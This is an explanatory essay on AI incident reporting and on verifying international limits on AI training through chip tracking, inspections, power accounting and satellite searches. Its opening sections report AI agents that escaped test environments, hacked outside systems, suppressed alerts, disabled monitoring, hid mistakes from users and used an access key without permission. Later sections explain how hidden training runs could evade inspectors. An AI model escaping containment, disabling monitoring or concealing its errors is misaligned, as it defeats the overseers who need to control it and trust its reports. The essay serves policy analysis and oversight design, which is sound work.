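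OpenAI's detection seems to have improved afterwards. On 20 September it noticed within minutes that an agent had got out of its test environment, although the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But in October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because a company's self-reports depend on its own logs, this kind of interference could leave them incomplete.

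#### Knowing and delaying

OpenAI said the 29-day delay occurred because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where officials first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Australian government was also slow, as the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email.

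CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI officials knew agents had taken over the dormant German wiki and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI said it made that decision because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after others had made it public.

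Reporting deadlines can only reduce delay. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied to the Medicare intrusion from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 58 days after the event. Under California's 15-day rule, the report would have been due 70 days after the event. But neither rule would have helped Australia much, because an intrusion that injured nobody probably falls below both reporting thresholds, and the reports go to state officials, not to a victim abroad.

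#### Knowing and misstating

In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had "ignored or missed" signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI misled people if it saw the signs and repeated its assurances anyway, but if it missed them, its assurances were wrong and may still have been sincere. No court has yet tested the allegation. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the company's efforts to be transparent since July.

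The complaint says that OpenAI had published 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. As IBTimes UK points out, these are not 80 successful attacks. The gap is hard to classify because OpenAI had warned that its September reports were not a comprehensive list. The public record may therefore have been correct but incomplete, like most of the false declarations in nuclear inspection. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, investigators cannot check the total.

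### What laboratory accidents teach about counting reports

A company that reports many incidents may be careless or may be more honest than its rivals. The same question has arisen for two decades about American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Those that hold "select agents", listed germs and toxins such as anthrax and Ebola, must immediately tell the federal government about any theft, loss or release, and file a written report within seven days.

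Some biological laboratories did not at first report their own accidents. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection usually carried by livestock, in the laboratory, and the university did not report it. A small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered the case the next year through public records requests. Federal inspectors then found more unreported exposures and suspended the university's work on select agents, and in 2008 the university paid $1 million to settle the case. Congress's audit office told legislators in 2007 that the lesson was to identify and remove whatever discourages laboratories from reporting.

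Reports then became much more common. The Associated Press had counted just over 100 accidents and missing shipments between 2003 and late 2007. USA Today counted more than 1,100 incidents between 2008 and 2012, about ten times as many a year. Laboratories probably reported more because they had seen what happened to Texas A&M and because the government had issued guidance in 2008 on what counted as a release, rather than because they had become ten times as dangerous. The two newsrooms may also have counted slightly different things, and more laboratories were doing this work.

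Reported accidents can rise even as laboratories become safer, because the number of reports depends on both how many accidents happen and what share of them people report. If laboratories have 100 accidents and report 20% of them, the government receives 20 reports. If better training then cuts the accidents to 80 and a clearer rule raises the reporting rate to 50%, the government receives 40.

To tell whether a rise in reports comes from greater candour or worse safety, officials need an outcome that is hard to hide, such as serious illness. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, found 11 laboratory infections among 727 reports from 2004 to 2010. If reports rise while infections stay flat, greater candour is the more likely cause. If both rise, the laboratories probably have a safety problem. Officials can't make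 this comparison if they receive only reports of infections, and other laboratories lose the chance to learn from near misses.

SB 53's reporting thresholds are so high that a year without reports would be weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's voluntary scheme of September 2026 covers smaller events. Its first six published cases include models that hid their mistakes from users and one that used an access key without permission, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI discovered the access key case on 25 May and published it 114 days later. It says it will now publish some reports before it has fixed the behaviour, which should shorten the delay. But staff send suspected cases to the company's own safety leaders, who decide which to investigate. OpenAI also warns against using the reports to judge how common such behaviour is.

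California's anonymised summaries will have a similar drawback, since readers won't be able to compare companies. But a company will have less reason to fear that an honest report will make it look worse than a rival that says nothing.

### The case for trusting developers first

California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) after vetoing a stricter bill. The report brought the phrase "trust but verify" into the state's policy, arguing that policy should use the industry's expertise and also build independent ways of checking its safety claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, considers how to do this.

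They argue that AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may soon be useless, but that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to its risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they hold much of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules.

The Medicare case supports them more than it first appears to. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government learned of it because OpenAI searched its records and sent an email. An outside inspector would have needed access to billions of runs and the skill to recognise a single bad one. Anthropic also announced its three incidents before anyone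 else did, although two weeks after Hugging Face had drawn attention to the problem. The table can't include any incidents that companies found and kept to themselves, and their number is unknown.

Verification is the weaker part of the arrangement. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and that more should follow SB 53. Since working on the report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves, which the report discloses, don't refute its argument, but they show how few people outside the companies and the government have the expertise to check either.

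Disclosures can also be used against the company that makes them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI quotes the company's own admissions, including the 80 losses of control and the disabled monitoring. Having seen this, some lawyers at other companies may advise looking less closely or writing less down. Illinois protects statements about risk and compliance that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, according to National Law Review. That may reassure companies worried about publishing honest mistakes, but it gives companies no reason to look for incidents they would rather not find.

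## Checking what declared data centres are used for

If Brockway had done its forbidden run in one of its declared buildings, inspectors would have found every chip where the company said it was, but they would still have needed to find out what the chips were doing. Researchers have worked out how an outsider could check this without obtaining the company's models, data or code, though much of the equipment has not been built.

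Their work goes back to Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model), Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips keep occasional records of their own work and that inspectors examine a random sample of the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' task into establishing whether the declared work took place, whether it obeys the rule, and whether the chips did anything else. The declaration for a single data centre can also be correct but incomplete, because a log can describe every listed job accurately and leave another out.

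### From counting chips to repeating the work

Inspectors begin by checking the chips for signs of tampering. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip, so inspectors can also compare the number with the register to confirm that the owner has not sold or swapped the chip. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building can remove the storage from a server and send the rest to a neutral site for inspection.

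Next, inspectors need a record of what each chip did. In Shavit's design, the firmware (software built into the chip) interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of a model's weights that is in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the inspectors receive only its hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so the inspectors learn nothing about the model. But changing the copy would change the hash, so the inspectors would notice if the owner replaced the copy.

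The owner also keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to weights matching that hash. Each step of training depends on the one before, so it should be hard to fake a transcript that ends in exactly the right weights. Shavit calls this plausible but does not claim to have proved it.

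Inspectors can then compare the transcript with measurements taken outside the chips. If the owner declares ten days of training on 50,000 chips, power meters should show ten days of heavy use, and the network should have carried the traffic such a run needs.

Finally, inspectors repeat some of the work. They load one set of intermediate weights, run the training data that came next, and check whether they get the next saved set. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces this idea to "proof-of-learning", a method for showing that a particular training process produced a model. If a model serves customers, inspectors can regenerate a sample of its recorded answers instead.

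### How many checks are enough

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors take a sample. If a share f of the recorded segments is false and inspectors repeat n of them at random, then

chance of finding a false one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. In a run of 10,000 segments, that means repeating 3% of the computation. The number of checks needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the share of records that are false, however many records there are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to records of network traffic, and calculates that if 0.1% of them are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

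Checks are more likely to catch a large violation because it falsifies a larger share of the records. Suppose Brockway moves its 174-day run to a declared site with 50,000 chips and reports that the chips were serving customers. Almost half of the year's records would be false, and five checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false one. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would take 14 hours at the same site. Misreporting it would falsify 0.16% of the year's records, and inspectors would need about 1,900 checks for a similar chance of finding a false one.

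These figures assume that every false segment fails when inspectors repeat it. If only half fail, inspectors need about twice as many checks. The figures also assume that Brockway recorded something for the hours of the forbidden run. If the records leave those hours out, no sample can include them, and inspectors have to notice that the records don't account for all of the chips' time.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine physically. The table assumes H100s that save a copy of their weights about once every ten days, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end.

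| Size of training run | Chips to inspect a year, out of 100,000 | Chips to inspect a year, out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Strictly, the guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold. Weights that a chip saved before a run crossed the threshold can't prove that the run later crossed it, because the owner could have stopped the run at that point.

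From similar figures, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed that each inspector would examine 1,000 chips a year and that the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of inspectors would have to grow in proportion to the stock of chips. It would also have to triple every year if efficiency tripled annually, as the MIRI draft assumes, even if nobody bought another chip.

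### What a matching result proves

Re-running an honestly reported computation may not reproduce its result exactly, because the result depends partly on the type of chip and on small random differences in how chips behave. Baker and colleagues think that engineers can remove the randomness with little overhead when a model is answering questions. For training, inspectors may have to allow for it statistically, and in some experiments the randomness was small compared with the signs of cheating. Inspectors need to set the tolerance carefully because they make so many comparisons. If one honest segment in a thousand fails by chance, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Inspectors should therefore follow up a single mismatch with more checks before accusing anyone.

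A match can also mislead, since an owner might construct a record that passes the re-run without having done the declared training. To prevent this, researchers have proposed requiring the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, and testing whether each saved version of the model has memorised the data it was most recently trained on. Some tests take little enough computation to run on every segment, which helps if only a few crucial segments are false.

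Baker and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with these tests have been limited and that nobody has shown which combination is sufficient. Random ordering is also unsuitable when a model generates its own training material during the run, as in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Frontier developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, so this is a serious gap.

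Once inspectors trust a transcript, they can check compliance with a compute threshold using simple arithmetic. To check compliance with a ban on certain methods or data, they would still have to judge what the transcript contains.

### Records from chips, cables and meters

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that depend on people and three that depend on equipment. The three that use equipment differ in where their evidence comes from.

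| Layer | What it shows | What it cannot show | Security weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions built into chips | Which code, model and data a chip used | Work on chips that lack the functions | The owner holds the chip, and inspectors may not trust its maker | Basic versions exist; secure ones may mean replacing millions of chips, with no firm date |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, between servers or out of the building | Work that never crosses the tapped cable | The tap could spy on the owner or miss a hidden channel | Months for a demonstration on outside cables; taps between chips need redesigned hardware |
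| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs of how hard chips are working | Exactly what the chips computed, or small runs within the margin of error | Someone could tamper with a sensor or imitate the expected pattern | Meters exist, but the method for interpreting them is unfinished, with no firm date |

#### Functions built into chips

A chip's report on its own work is only as reliable as the software that produces it. A feature called secure boot is meant to let the chip start only with approved software. Another, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to evaluate AI confidentially.

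The parties to that pilot wanted it to work. Under a treaty, a hostile owner could spend months alone with the chip, perhaps with help from its designer. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a similar feature, an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Shavit expects the chips' defences to fail against a determined state, and relies on physical inspection because most hardware attacks leave damage that an inspector can find.

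#### Network taps

Inspectors could check what a data centre is doing by tapping its cables, without having to trust the AI chips. The most informative taps would read what individual chips send to one another, but chipmakers keep those connections proprietary and often build them into the same package as the chip. Taps between servers are easier to fit but capture less. At 100 gigabytes a second, the traffic through one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only samples. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. The owner might also have to share encryption keys, at least with equipment that both sides trust.

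Cankaya and colleagues avoid some of these problems by placing the tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. Their device would hash everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors would later choose some of the hashes, and the owner would have to supply the data behind them to a secure facility for checking. Splitters that divide a beam of light without electronics would let the owner see every bit the inspectors receive, so the two sides would not need a processor they both trust.

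The device is meant to stop the owner from secretly taking out the results of a forbidden run, but it would not detect the run in progress. It works only if someone makes sure that the results cannot leave the building any other way. A forbidden model could still do research inside, although its findings would have to leave through the tap. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, not a finished device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

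#### Analogue sensors

Power meters and similar sensors are useful for finding work that is missing from the records. Inspectors add up the declared computation and compare it with how hard the chips seem to have worked, a method called compute accounting:

share of time explained = declared FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

The difficulty is that utilisation, the share of their top speed that chips achieve, can range from under 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. Suppose Brockway has a site with 50,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and declares 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work for a 30-day month. At 40% utilisation, that work would take up 96% of the chips' time. If the chips actually achieve 50%, it would take up only 77%, leaving enough time for another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over seven months, the unexplained time would be enough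 for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Inspectors can protect themselves by assuming that every owner is highly efficient, but an honest owner with inefficient software will then look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such owners technical help, which a government may not want to offer a rival. Power readings narrow the range only somewhat, because the same electricity can produce different numbers of operations depending on the task and the temperature. Sensors are therefore better suited to limits on very large runs than to a limit as low as the MIRI draft's.

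Baker and colleagues regard the layers as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. The technical layers are less independent than this suggests, because taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, and sensor readings are weak evidence unless a re-run confirms the declared work. The researchers also base their confidence on a literature review and 18 interviews. They could outline a plausible solution to each problem, but they say the technical layers could probably be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress.

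### Telling training from ordinary use

Many agreements would let a data centre serve customers but not train a large new model. Inspectors would want to distinguish these uses without seeing the code. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing something unrelated, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips from monitoring until someone finds a way.

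Power use offers clues about whether a data centre is training AI, but a state that wanted to cheat would know what the inspectors were measuring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to recognise training by such a state from these clues. It would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn what each kind of work looks like on those particular chips.

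Researchers began assembling the means to test this in 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips during training, serving and unrelated work, including some of training hidden inside declared serving. It also cites a set of instrumented chips from Amodo Design for AI security research. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the same problem and cites a workshop paper by Rahman and Tajdari on detecting hidden training from telemetry, the readings that equipment reports about itself. Good results on such recordings would be encouraging, but training hidden in a laboratory test is probably easier to recognise than training hidden by a state trying to avoid detection.

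Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about making large training runs impractical at a site than about recognising them. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while a written answer to a customer is very little data. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but limit the group's connection to everything else, leaving enough capacity for text but too little for training updates. This would require physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to code. The method suits a site that only serves customers, but it would also stop permitted training on more than 128 chips.

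The same restriction would help against training spread over many sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, but each would do only 5 × 10²⁴, so an inspector who looked at one site's total would see nothing above the threshold. Shavit's transcripts help because the owner has to explain the whole history of the weights on a chip, including training done elsewhere. Shavit also suggests treating all owners as one when choosing which chips to inspect, in case several are cooperating. Scher and Thiergart conclude that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring, which would make the system more expensive and intrusive.

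### A data centre that both sides trust

An owner won't hand its transcripts to a rival's inspectors, and the inspectors won't trust a re-run on the owner's machines. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes building a data centre that both sides have verified and combining it with single-purpose verification hardware inside the data centres under inspection.

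Baker and colleagues explain how a smaller version could work. The inspecting side supplies the chips, secures them and runs the tests. The inspected side controls the room around them, supervises the operators, blocks radio signals and checks everything that leaves. Large amounts of confidential data can go in, but only a short answer comes out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

This would protect secrets better than letting inspectors read the code, but it would make disputes harder to settle. If the result is "fail" and the owner says the test was faulty, other governments would have little evidence to judge by. Releasing more detail would help them but would also reveal more about the model. The owner would also have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required, including customers' conversations if the site serves the public.

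A working system of this kind would make refusing inspection stronger evidence of guilt, because owners would have fewer honest reasons to refuse a check that revealed only whether they had passed. Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt, comparing it to refusing a financial audit, but that is too strong while inspection would expose commercial and military secrets, as Iraq's conduct in the 1990s showed.

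### Inspecting before the technology is ready

Most of these methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart find that greater physical access can often substitute for immature technology. If chips cannot securely report their location, inspectors can count them and install cameras to check that they stay there. They think states with the political will could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon.

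Harack and colleagues are less optimistic about the present. They judge that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The two teams disagree largely because they make different assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders want an agreement enough to open their data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies also use AI and will keep their secrets, and that developers can train efficiently across scattered sites. A government that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to reveal more than one that could wait.

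Access also replaces some technologies better than others. An inspector can count chips and trace cables by eye, but cannot see what the chips are computing. Without trustworthy records or a facility that both sides trust to rerun the computation, she would have to read the code and logs that the owner most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart themselves call such mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

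Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, could be a quicker route. They place a secure processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the processor could count operations and sign records of training, and would erase its secrets if someone broke in. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

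Research on hardware mechanisms had little funding when Baker and colleagues looked in 2025. They counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and $2 million to $10 million that a philanthropic funder had announced for hardware mechanisms more broadly. ARIA, a British government research agency, also commissioned a report on FlexHEGs, which was published in April 2025.

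## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Inspecting declared data centres won't reveal a forbidden training run at a site inspectors don't know about. An enforcer can look for such sites by tracing where chips went after they left the factory, or by searching for places that could house a lot of them. The United States has been tracing chips since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Those controls are the closest thing to a test of whether a government can keep track of chips that someone wants to hide, although they were not written to enforce a limit on training.

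### Following chips from the factory

Few companies can make AI chips, which makes them easier to trace than most goods. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that sits beside them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If these companies gave an inspectorate their records, it could draw up an account:

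unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared − chips scrapped

Inspectors checked South Africa's uranium in much the same way, by working out how much the enrichment plant could have produced. But a small percentage error in a large total can hide many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. An error of 1% in that count is about 200,000 chips, and 96,000 H100s are enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

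Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known small companies and some unknown. If those 3.36 million chips are as fast as H100s, there are enough for 35 hidden clusters of 96,000, though most are probably used for ordinary commercial work. A government could trace more chips than Epoch AI because it can demand sales records that outsiders never see.

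A seller's records don't show where a chip goes after the buyer resells it. Nvidia's chips typically go into servers that other companies build, and those servers may pass through distributors before they reach a data centre. A register of owners, like the one most countries keep for cars, would show these later sales if every seller had to report the next buyer. Customs officers could then compare shipments with the register, although smugglers will declare the chips as something else.

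Malaysia, which has many new data centres, has built part of such a system. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for moving high-performance American chips, even those only passing through, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The two figures are most useful when compared. A company that has imported 10,000 chips but draws only 3 megawatts has either left most of them unused or sent them elsewhere. Baker and colleagues would add the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre parts, since a violator who buys chips through a shell company may forget to buy the cooling equipment that way too.

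Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of this kind to keep working even if dangerous training comes to need far fewer chips, because each chip has its own record. They are less hopeful about chips already in circulation when tracking began, because those have to be found one building at a time, and the buildings get smaller as the number of chips needed falls. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, which have caused much of the trouble with export controls.

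### How much electricity gives a site away

Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment. The table applies that rate to smaller sites. The training times assume H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

| Chips | Power | Comparable user | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
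|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | A large office building | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | A medium-sized factory or an ordinary data centre | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | A steelworks with an electric furnace, or about 125,000 American homes | 29 days |

A data centre that draws 150 megawatts is conspicuous because it usually needs its own substation, and the grid operator will know about it long before it opens. Its power demand also differs from that of a steelworks, where the load jumps each time the furnace melts a new batch. The owner could avoid the grid by generating power on site, but would then need gas turbines and a pipeline, which are also hard to hide. The owner could disguise the demand better by building beside an aluminium smelter, which can draw several hundred megawatts day and night.

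A 15-megawatt site does not stand out. The electricity company knows about it, but an industrial country has many customers of that size, and an inspector would need some other reason to single it out. A violator with 10,000 chips could therefore complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months without its electricity use attracting attention. Power records are almost useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, like the one in the MIRI draft, because 960 chips could finish the run in a month on 1.4 megawatts. The power needed for a given run also falls over time, because each generation of chips does more work for the same electricity.

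### What satellites have found and missed

Epoch AI runs the best-documented public search for AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July, cited an earlier figure of 15% of chips. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

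The searchers usually start from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database, and then look for the site in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings on it matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

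The cooling equipment also shows how big the site is. Epoch AI uses the number and width of the fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the chips can use. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in the permit. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly, though. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the first estimate was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because the team had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

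The survey misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together may hold a lot of computing power. Amazon's standard building is another difficulty because it can contain tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using the chips, even at a site it has measured well.

The chance of finding a hidden data centre could be higher or lower than 46%. The companies in the database mostly built in the open and often publicised their sites, while a violator would not announce its site and might lie on the permit. The survey also puts large sites first and covers the United States much better than other countries, so some of the missing 54% reflects work that nobody has done yet. Intelligence agencies have sharper satellites than the ones Epoch AI rents, and can intercept messages and recruit informants. It is not publicly known how well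 they would do against a government that was trying to hide a cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. At Colossus's power use per chip, it would be nearer 6,700. Scher and Thiergart doubt that ordinary satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, but suggest infrared, because a building full of busy chips may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. The methods militaries already use to detect underground construction might expose a buried site. With hidden nuclear plants, the first clue usually came from an intelligence service, and satellite images of data centres are likewise likely to confirm suspicions more often than raise them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends satellite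 images as one tool among several.

### How many chips have slipped through

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers had to extrapolate from reported deals and other indirect evidence. If the middle figure is about right, and the chips were comparable to H100s, that year's smuggling was more than enough for a hidden cluster of 96,000. But the chips probably went to many buyers, and to build such a cluster, one buyer would have had to gather them in one place.

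Court cases provide a minimum. The US government says that it has charged 17 people in six investigations under President Trump, over chips worth billions of dollars in total, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Three cases show how the trade works:

- In Texas, a company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.
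- In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The firm they allegedly used had a property company's name but had never sold any property.
- In New York, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026, including one of its founders. The indictment describes sales of about $2.5 billion to a company in South-East Asia as part of a scheme to divert servers to China, and alleges that the group set out dummy servers for auditors to count.

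At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the Texas case involved about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the think tank's middle estimate for one year. The New York charges, if a court upholds them, are more worrying for anyone designing an inspection, because an auditor can count boxes with the right shape and labels and still be wrong.

### Megaspeed and the supplier's word

Nvidia knows more than anyone about where its chips go, so an enforcer would want to rely on it. Its dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, are the best public test of whether doing so is safe.

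Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Bloomberg found that it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That would buy nearly 150,000 chips at H100 prices, though the true number may be lower because newer models cost more. Running them all would take around 220 megawatts. An investigator could compare that with the power Megaspeed's data centres were drawing, and would not need Nvidia's help.

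The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents visited the company with the Singapore police. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later explained the decision by saying that new servers often sat in their boxes at data centres for weeks or months, and that Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

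Nvidia continued to give public assurances after it had stopped selling to Megaspeed because of the boxes. In October 2025 it denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, Shilov reports. In November Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. On 29 October 2026 he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, and a spokesperson called the earlier allegations "debunked", according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*.

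Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He maintained that his earlier statements had been truthful and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led the company to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he had learned of the "no sell" listing only some time after his general counsel made it. Several accusations remain unresolved.

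| Claim | Where it stood on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips have reached China illegally | Huang admits it |
| Megaspeed or its affiliates sent them there | US authorities suspect it and are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says Nvidia has found no proof |
| Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 | Chris McGuire, a former White House official, alleges it. The government's November statement does not address it |
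| Megaspeed's chips have turned up in Shanghai | Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports of this at the hearing |
| Nvidia knowingly sold chips for diversion | Warren accuses Huang of a deliberate strategy. Huang denies it |

Huang's remark about counting every chip may have been true in a narrow sense, because he spoke of Megaspeed's "deployments" and Nvidia could have counted every chip that was installed and switched on without opening the boxes. Megaspeed had given a similar assurance in December 2025, when it said that visits by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, according to NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*. At least one of the three had stopped doing business with Megaspeed by then.

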